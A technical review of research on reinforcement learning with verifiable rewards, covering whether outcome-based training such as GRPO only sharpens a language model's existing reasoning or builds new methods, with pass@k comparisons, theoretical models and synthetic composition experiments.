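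The untrained model also treats all points alike, which matters most for the question of shortcuts. The training problems have the same symmetry, so the model never learns anything about a particular point and can't memorise answers. The theorem therefore shows that training produces an efficient general method rather than a wasteful one, but not that it would still produce a general method if a memorised shortcut were available.

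The researchers dropped most of these conditions in simulations. They used sampled rollouts and trained one-layer networks from tiny random weights, so the networks had almost no initial preference for stepping forwards. One network trained on chains of 12 points, always starting within four links of the end. It solved every test problem, including those that started up to 11 links from the end, and always took the direct route. A network trained on all distances did slightly worse, solving 99.3% of problems and taking the direct route on 94.2%.

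### Easy problems in larger models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on shuffled systems of equations. Each system had 15 variables with values of 0 or 1, and most variables depended on one or two others. The models had to find the value of one variable. In every test problem, the longest path from a known value to that variable was 14 steps.

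| Path lengths in training | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on the hardest problems ended up near chance, which is about 50%. The models in the last row did far better on those problems without training on any of them. Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Qwen reached 96.8% with three difficulty levels spread from easy to hard but again scored 52.9% with three hard levels. Training only on very simple problems also failed to carry over to the hardest ones.

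A network with 100 million parameters gave a similar result on arithmetic word problems. It had learned from worked solutions with up to ten operations, and the test problems needed 20. After GRPO on 20-operation problems alone, it solved 43% of the test problems at least once in 128 attempts. It solved 85% when training covered 10 to 20 operations, and 79% when training stopped at 17. This test is more lenient than the one for Qwen and Llama, which measured a single attempt.

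To find out what method Qwen used, the researchers gave it problems whose relevant variables formed a single chain. An AI judge examined 100 correct solutions and found that in 98 of them Qwen had traced the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculated forwards. Qwen had almost certainly seen substitution in its pretraining data, so GRPO probably didn't teach it the idea. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that practice on shorter problems made a sound method reliable on longer ones.

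### Choosing among existing strategies

Other theorists treat outcome training as a way of choosing between strategies the model already has. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, divide a response into two stages. The model picks a reasoning pattern, such as checking each line or checking only at the end, and then carries it out. Each pattern has a fixed success rate, so training can change only how often the model picks it. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best achievable probabilities are

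new probability of a pattern ∝ old probability × exp(success rate / β)

Suppose a model uses pattern A 95% of the time, with a 40% success rate, and pattern B 5% of the time, with a 70% success rate. Its overall accuracy is 41.5%. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses B 51% of the time and reaches about 55% accuracy. As β approaches zero, the model uses B almost always and its accuracy approaches 70%, which is the limit because the model can't get better at carrying out B.

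Training can take a very long time to settle on the best pattern if that pattern is rare at the start. Suppose a model uses the best pattern 5% of the time, a decent one 70% and a poor one 25%, with success rates of 90%, 60% and 10%. Its overall accuracy is 49%. In this simplified setting, the initial push on a pattern is proportional to its probability times the gap between its success rate and the average. That gives 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02 for the best pattern and 0.70 × 0.11 ≈ 0.08 for the decent one, so the decent pattern gains faster at first and the best one takes over later. Chen and colleagues prove that their bound on this delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. They suggest first using supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain more of the best pattern.

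Their experiments partly support the theory. On number puzzles, long arithmetic and harder mathematics problems, trained models shifted towards patterns with higher success rates. The researchers measured those rates by giving the models partial responses that already followed a particular pattern. The rates often stayed about the same after training, most clearly on the number puzzles, but they sometimes changed. So the assumption that training never improves how well a model carries out a pattern is only an approximation.

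### A theorem about transfer

A strategy that earns reward on the training problems may or may not suit a new one. Cheng and colleagues extend the two-stage approach to predict what happens. In their theory, the model represents each problem x as a list of numbers, φ(x), which training doesn't change. The overlap between a new target problem and training problem i is

cᵢ = φ(target) · φ(i) / |φ(i)|²

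Here the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. An overlap of 0 means that training on problem i has no effect on the choice of strategy for the target. For any strategy z, the theorem then gives

new P(z | target) ∝ old P(z | target) × ∏ᵢ [new P(z | i) / old P(z | i)]^cᵢ

Training therefore multiplies a strategy's probability on the target by its growth on each training problem, raised to the power of the overlap.

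Suppose a model can solve counting problems either by deriving a formula or by listing every case. The training problem has too many cases to list, so only the formula works. The target problem has so many irregular exceptions that only listing works, but it looks similar enough to the training problem to have an overlap of 0.5.

| | Formula | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Training problem, before | 20% | 80% |
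| Training problem, after | 80% | 20% |
| Growth | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| Growth carried over (power 0.5) | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| Target, before | 40% | 60% |
| Target, after | 73% | 27% |

The last row comes from 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, rescaled to add up to 100%. The model's use of a valid strategy rises from 20% to 80% on the training problem but falls from 60% to 27% on the target. If the formula had also worked on the target, the same training would have raised the use of a valid strategy there from 40% to 73%.

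The theorem also describes the end point of training when the penalty for drift is close to zero. A strategy's support is the sum of the overlaps cᵢ over all training problems on which it works. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support, and M the set of strategies that work on the target. Then

P(valid strategy | target) = old P(in both S and M | target) / old P(in S | target)

In the example, S contains only the formula and M contains only listing, so the chance of a valid choice falls to zero. Now suppose the model also knows recursion, which works on both problems, and that on the target it initially uses the formula 40% of the time, recursion 20% and listing 40%. S then contains the formula and recursion. Training eliminates listing but keeps the other two in the same ratio, so the model picks recursion 0.2/0.6 = 33% of the time. If recursion is the only strategy that works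 on this target, the chance of a valid choice rises from 20% to 33%.

The proof requires the training problems' representations to be independent, so that learning one problem doesn't interfere with another. To calculate exact target scores from the model's strategy choices, Cheng and colleagues also make a stronger assumption that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the target. Real training could easily violate this assumption, for example if practice in algebra reduced arithmetic errors everywhere.

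Their experiments show both gains and losses. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning benchmark and fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on one for using software tools. Google's Gemma model, trained on the same problems, fell on the first and rose on the second. In one failure, the trained Qwen model wrote the correct tool call, then simulated further interaction and repeated the call. The theorem is compatible with all these changes, but that is weak support because, without measured overlaps, it could explain a gain or a loss on any benchmark.

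### Which assumptions separate the results

| | Ran-Milo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | The next step | A whole reasoning pattern | A whole strategy |
| What training can change | How often it steps forward, on every problem | How often it picks each pattern | How often it picks each strategy, and how well it carries strategies out in training |
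| What stays fixed | How the network reads each link | Each pattern's success rate | The list of strategies and the representation of problems |

The main difference is whether training selects single steps or whole strategies. Suppose an untrained model steps forward half the time on the chain task, and training raises this to 99%. Its chance of following 11 links in a row rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 90%. Training has only strengthened a common step, but this has made a very rare complete solution routine. The strategy-selection models can't describe how a strategy is built from smaller steps, because they begin with a complete list of strategies. They show how sharpening could work, but they assume that training adds no strategies.

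The chain model, by contrast, uses the same parameters for every point and distance, so any improvement on short paths carries over to long ones. This limits how well it represents a large language model, which could learn separate habits for short and long problems, or for algebra and planning.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model that chooses from a fixed set of skills at every step. Training strengthens a choice only if that choice raises the chance of a correct final answer. If correct steps have a consistent advantage over the alternatives, training converges on the correct sequence, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the sequence's length. Otherwise, training can settle on a worse sequence, even if the network could represent the correct one and has enough data. The base model's initial habits may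 then determine the result.

It is still unclear how large this advantage is in real language models. Researchers could estimate it by sampling many continuations of a rollout after a correct step and after a wrong one, then comparing the success rates. In the simplified chain example, an untrained model that starts three links from the end succeeds 62.5% of the time after a correct first step and 50% of the time after a jump. From twenty links away, both rates are almost exactly 50%.

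## Can the trained model solve problems that its base model could not?

Researchers can test whether training adds new abilities by giving a trained model and its base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and comparing which problems each one solves at least once. The best-known comparison of this kind, by Yue and colleagues, supports the sharpening view. Their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

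### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues used six mathematics benchmarks to test models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested two programming models and one that solves geometry problems with diagrams, but these three had started from models that were already fine-tuned. Each model typically made 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

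The base models overtook the trained ones in all three subjects as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
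|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. After training with five other algorithms, pass@256 on these problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, so there was little narrowing early in training.

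Lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions by measuring the perplexity of those solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. The researchers used 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical responses, and the researchers took this as further evidence of sharpening.

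Perplexity would be weak evidence for this even with a larger sample, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, and every other token has a probability of 0.9. The solution's perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the decisive token also had a probability of 0.9.

The pass@k comparison can detect when training lets a model solve problems its base model could not. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. RLVR, by contrast, uses only the model's own attempts.

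### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@k doesn't necessarily reflect reasoning.

To check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

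Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with its base model, which had overtaken it at large k on the AIME in tests by Yue and colleagues. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and some of its verdicts were checked by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

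The trained model is therefore more likely to write out a complete and correct argument. It's less clear that the base model couldn't find one, because incomplete reasoning also fails the measure. Yue and colleagues set aside one of the base model's AIME solutions as ambiguous because it skipped steps. If the judge rejected many solutions like that, the base model's score would be too low.

### Longer training

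*ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model, according to Liu (2026) in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team suspected the experiments behind the sharpening view of covering only one subject and ending before the models had explored much. The team reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite another team that found statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a persistent lead on recent programming problems.

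Training for more steps is not enough by itself to expand what a model can solve. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training continued on the same 2,000 problems. If prolonged training does expand a model's abilities, the variety of problems probably matters too.

The model's earlier training may also matter. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers before RLVR. Across six mathematics benchmarks, RLVR raised its average pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. For a Qwen model trained directly from its base, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, but pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%. The OLMo model from before RLVR could still overtake the trained one beyond 64 attempts, but the result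 shows that RLVR can raise the chance of solving a problem within many attempts as well as on the first.

### Solutions the model never samples

Yue and colleagues attribute their results to how RLVR collects data. Training is on-policy, meaning it uses rollouts from the current model, so it can't reward a solution that never appears in them. The space of possible texts is vast, but nearly all rollouts resemble what the base model would write, and those that stray far from it are usually nonsense.

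The argument strictly holds only for solutions with a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the argument concerns solutions that are too rare to turn up in training. Suppose training visits each problem 20 times with eight rollouts per visit, or 160 rollouts in all. If a correct solution has a fixed probability of 1% per rollout, the model has an 80% chance of finding it at least once. That chance falls to 27% if the probability is 0.2%, and to about 0.02% if it is one in a million.

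Those probabilities do change, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. In the chain-following simulations by Ran-Milo and colleagues, for example, a network that practised only on short paths also solved longer ones. Experiments on synthetic tasks that the base model almost never solves test how far this transfer extends in language models. A model therefore can't be rewarded directly for a solution it never samples, but it may still learn the parts of that solution from other problems.

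### Overtraining

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

Suppose one of the eight rollouts succeeds. If the true success rate is 1/8, then

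pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

which leaves practically no room for improvement. More generally, a small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k by that increase multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p = 1/8. Further training on a problem with p = 1/8 can still raise pass@1, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256, which is already almost 1. The training can also make the model concentrate on its most common solutions and lose rarer ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, it can also lose the only solutions it had to other problems.

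A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a success rate well below 1/8. A problem with a 1% success rate produces exactly one success in 7.5% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 92%. The researchers therefore also averaged over the success rates that could have produced each result. By this estimate, a small increase in the success rate raised pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes as on a problem with one. The argument still holds, but further training on a problem with one success can still raise pass@256.

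The training run went as predicted. Problems with seven or eight successful rollouts made up 16% of the training weight at first and 64% by the end. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The run used REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and keeps updating on problems whose rollouts all succeed. GRPO skips those problems, but training with it also left pass@256 below the base model's on all four benchmarks in the study.

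The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256, with larger declines at higher rates.

Every rollout in the restricted run was wrong, so the updates never rewarded a correct solution and only made the sampled mistakes less likely. This left more probability for other attempts, including correct ones. The base model could also already solve many of the problems. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. The experiment shows that RLVR can raise pass@256 above the base model's, but the cause may be more varied attempts instead of a new method.

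The researchers also tracked 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but only 27 more than once and 3 at least five times. By epoch 20 it solved 38 of the 265, but it failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so many of the losses must be real.

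The gains are harder to judge, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The base model would probably solve some of the 265 problems too if it were given a second batch of attempts.

An adjusted method gave most weight to problems the model rarely or never solved. On three benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points, while pass@256 matched the base model's or exceeded it by up to 0.4 points. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems in a single training run. Most of the narrowing in these experiments was therefore avoidable, but the evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve is weak.

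### Which problems the model loses

Zhou (2026) calls these crossings pass@k inversion in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. In Zhou's account, the losses are mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves in a single attempt but would usually solve at least once in 256. If the success rate is 1%, all eight rollouts in a group fail 92% of the time, and the problem then gives GRPO no training signal. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters, so the correct solution may become even rarer before the model ever samples it.

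To prevent this, Zhou kept the model close to its base on problems that the base model had not solved in eight attempts, and applied GRPO to the rest. Average pass@1 over three runs was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

These results need independent confirmation. The paper counts 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved, but only 201 among all problems. Its figures for the base model and one of the GRPO runs at k = 1 and k = 256 also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks.

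Some loss may be unavoidable if different problems need different strategies. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems only with algebra and another 30 only with a diagram, and cannot solve the other 10 with either. If it uses each strategy half the time, its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@16 is almost 90%. If training makes it choose algebra 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to about 60%, but pass@16 falls to about 64%.

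Liu proves a general version. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any shift between strategies that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems, the base model will overtake the trained one at some k. Training need not lower any success rate if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. Liu suggests that these conditions reconcile ProRL's results with those of Yue and colleagues, since the pass@k curves cross only if success rates fall on the hardest problems.

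Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but the theorem behind this assumes a fixed list of strategies and fixes how well each one works. It therefore doesn't cover a model that learns to carry out a strategy better or combines steps into a new one. Liu trained no models, and the main comparison with published results uses Zhou's figures.

### Abandoned openings

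A model can stop solving a problem without losing the ability to carry out the solution. Zhou and Li studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, and the researchers grouped them by first number and operation. For instance, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 might start with "4 ×" or "5 −".

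One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format, so the study measured how the model's range of solutions narrowed from step 50 onwards. By step 275, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) had risen from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts had fallen from 34% to 11%. Pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) had fallen from 60% to 39%. This was still above the base model's 23%, presumably because training had fixed the format.

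The researchers then supplied the openings themselves. In 28 cases, the model had used an opening at step 50 but never did so in 320 attempts at step 275. When given that opening, the later model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier one. The difference is within the margin of error. The later model had almost stopped starting these solutions, but training had not measurably reduced its ability to complete them.

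This can make a model appear to lack a skill it has. If a problem has only one workable opening, and the model chooses it once in a thousand attempts and solves the problem in half of those cases, its pass@256 on that problem is 12%.

Countdown solutions are short, so little can go wrong after the first calculation. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li gave a trained model first calculations that its base model had used but that the trained model no longer produced. Starting from these, it reached correct answers 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. As in Countdown, the trained model could still use many of the first calculations it had stopped producing, although later errors mattered more.

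### What pass@k can show about strategies

Pass@k only measures whether answers are correct, so it can miss a change of strategy. Zhou and Li describe a word problem about baking cookies on which a Qwen model's pass@64 was 100% both before and after RLVR. The base model worked backwards from the final number of cookies in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and set up an equation in 53 of them.

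A low score doesn't prove that a strategy is absent either. If a model fails a problem 256 times, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. More attempts lower this limit further but also give the model more chances to guess the answer.

If a trained model still outperforms its base model at very large k on problems whose answers are hard to guess, it's probably doing something the base model almost never does. It could be using a new method, carrying out a familiar method more accurately, or simply giving its answer in a valid format. To tell which, researchers need to classify the solutions and separately test whether the base model can finish a solution when given the first part.

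## Can training build new methods out of skills the model already has?

Pretraining data is so large and varied that researchers can rarely tell whether a method is new to a model or just rare in that data. Several groups have therefore taught models a few artificial skills, held back examples of combining them, and tested whether outcome rewards would produce the combinations. These experiments are the best evidence that RLVR can do more than make a model's existing methods more likely. They also show that training tends to fail unless the model already succeeds occasionally.

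### Composing string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that each change a string of characters, for example by reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct answers to single-function problems, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed. Later problems also omitted the definitions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function in fine-tuning.

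In the second stage, the model practised on compositions of two functions, with a reward only for the correct final string. The researchers trained on compositions from one set of functions and tested on compositions from another. One three-function problem asked for the output of this expression:

```
func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))
```

The innermost function runs first. func_2 removes vowels, leaving "htk". func_14 doubles each letter, giving "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates between lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". A model trained only by RFT applied a single function and answered "hToEk". A model trained by GRPO on single functions skipped the doubling and answered "hTk". The model trained by GRPO on pairs got the answer right, although it first doubled the letters of the original string, including the vowels, and had to backtrack.

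Training with GRPO on pairs of functions raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from about 1% to 15% on four-function problems, neither of which the model had practised. After GRPO on single functions, accuracy was about 90% on single functions, but below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer problems. RFT on pairs reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for GRPO, and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems.

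The kinds of mistakes also changed. According to an AI judge, the other models ignored the composition in more than half of their responses to three-function problems and misread its structure in more than 35%. The model trained by GRPO on pairs never ignored the composition. Its most common failure, at 55%, was to follow the right structure but apply one of the functions incorrectly.

Such slips don't fully explain the drop on longer problems. If errors were independent, a score of 64% on pairs would imply about 80% accuracy per function (0.8² = 0.64) and about 51% on three functions. The model scored about half that. Functions that lengthen the string may make later steps harder, or the model may still have composed three functions less reliably than two.

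On the harder problems, the pass@k curves showed the opposite pattern to those of Yue and colleagues. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues suspect that new skills don't show up on ordinary benchmarks because base models already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

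They also tested whether practice with strings would help with Countdown, a number puzzle. A model fine-tuned on both the string functions and basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Training it with GRPO on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training it on a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35%, although neither run included any Countdown problems. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. Practice in composition therefore helped only when the model already had the basic skills to compose. The model may have learned a more general habit, such as working through every part of a problem before answering, since that would help in both tasks.

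### Compressed steps in an artificial grammar

Llama's pretraining data included a lot of code, where nested functions are common, so Llama may have learned to compose functions from that code. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this kind of objection to the string experiment. To avoid it, they pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar. Each rule turns one of 20 letters into a string of two to six letters, or turns that string back into the letter. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of rewrites that applied one rule at a time.

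The researchers then used GRPO to train the model to reduce a long word to a single target letter. The reward required the right final letter and a properly formatted chain of steps, but did not check whether the steps obeyed the rules. Suppose the word is "ciqgda", the target is "t", and the rules include iq → s, gd → j, csj → k and ka → t. A solution that applies one rule at a time is

ciqgda → csgda → csja → ka → t

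Because the researchers knew every rule, they could sort each step in the model's solutions into one of four types:

| Type | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | gd → j | Applies one rule |
| Macro | csgd → k | Applies gd → j and then csj → k in a single step |
| Parallel | iqgd → sj | Applies iq → s and gd → j at once to separate parts of the word |
| Spurious | csgd → t | Breaks the rules, since no sequence of them leads from csgd to t |

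The model had 256 tokens per attempt. On the easiest of five levels, a solution made of primitive steps fit within this limit. On each higher level, the shortest such solution exceeded the limit by one more step than on the level before, so the model had to combine steps or break the rules.

Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 problems (17.5%) but none of the 32 on the two hardest levels. All 32,768 attempts on those levels failed, so the model's average success rate there is below about 1 in 11,000 at 95% confidence. After GRPO training on only the three easier levels, the model solved problems from both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

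Early successes relied mostly on primitive steps. Macros began to increase around training step 5,000 and outnumbered primitive steps by about training step 12,500. Parallel steps became common later still. By the end, most of the macros in the model's solutions had also appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model had built up a stock of reusable steps rather than finding a new lucky combination each time.

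RFT improved faster than GRPO at first and then levelled off. It also produced some macros and parallel steps, but it reused macros less than GRPO did and kept generating spurious steps.

Whether macros appeared depended on pretraining. The researchers varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions, the rewrites that turn a string back into a letter. With weak weighting, GRPO never reliably produced macros or parallel steps. With stronger weighting, they appeared earlier and more often. In one control, contractions were as frequent overall as in a more strongly weighted run, but fewer of them came one after another. That model behaved much like one pretrained without extra weighting. The model therefore needed experience of carrying out several contractions in a row, as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

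A macro is arguably a new method, because the pretraining data contained no macros and the reward was the same for a valid macro as for a spurious step that happened to reach the target. However, a macro only does the work of steps the model already knew, and with a longer token limit the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time.

### Simplifying Boolean circuits

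A macro in this grammar is a fixed string of letters, so the model could have memorised a list of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which are sequences of logical operations on values of 0 or 1. The model had to simplify each circuit within 128 tokens. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to remove one operation at a time, with arbitrary symbols for the operations. This training included none of the macros they later studied.

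For example, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so B XOR B is always 0, and A XOR 0 is A. A primitive solution writes out both steps, while a macro replaces the whole expression with A in one step.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasingly hard levels. All these solutions used at least one valid macro, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

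The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings. Its use of four simplifications shows how far the learning transferred:

| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

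The first three simplifications all remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The last works because the whole expression equals X, whatever Y is. The model extended what it had learned to a simplification similar to the trained ones, but not to one that works for a different reason.

### Starting from no successes

In the grammar and circuit experiments, the model could solve some training problems from the start. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to train a model on problems it never solved beforehand. Their set of programming tasks, DELTA, includes a version of Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions.

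In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward, because every rollout scored 0.

The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This gives partial credit, but it is still an outcome reward because it ignores how the model arrived at the program. Improvement stopped after about 100 steps, with the model writing a fully correct program less than 1% of the time. When the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the test puzzles.

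Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after long training with little visible progress. The model probably solved a few problems even while the graph looked flat. Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 rollouts. If only one in a thousand succeeded, GRPO would still have had about 350 successes to reinforce.

Reusing the model's past successes and showing it which tests it had failed both made the jump come earlier, but the first slowed the final improvement and the second made training less stable. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related. After some basic puzzles, the model succeeded if it trained on a family that also involved matching colour patterns, but not if it trained on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits. On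 a harder family called PREPEND, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit.

To study transfer, the researchers used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The model could already solve a few of the basic problems, so the all-or-nothing reward was enough. They trained it on six features separately, such as gravity or a moving container, and then tested it on several kinds of new problem:

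| Test problems | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Same features and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Same features, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same features, moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Same features, much harder | Below 10% |
| New combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near 0% |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the combinations. Sun and colleagues think this transfer worked because a program can handle gravity and a moving container in separate pieces of code. Transfer to combined skills was much weaker on OMEGA, their earlier mathematics benchmark. The failure on repeating motion suggests that the model had not learned to write a sufficiently general and accurate simulator, since one would reproduce that motion without having to recognise the pattern.

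### How much prior exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO. They counted a solution as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its answer were right.

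On problems within the pretraining range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sharpening view predicts. On longer problems, the result depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 at those lengths and at 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce such gains consistently. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithm if some test it on benchmarks the base model already handles well and others on artificial tasks it can barely handle.

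Another experiment varied how much the model saw of a new setting during pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second, such as teachers in a school. GRPO then trained the model equally on both settings, with problems of up to 20 operations. GRPO failed in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

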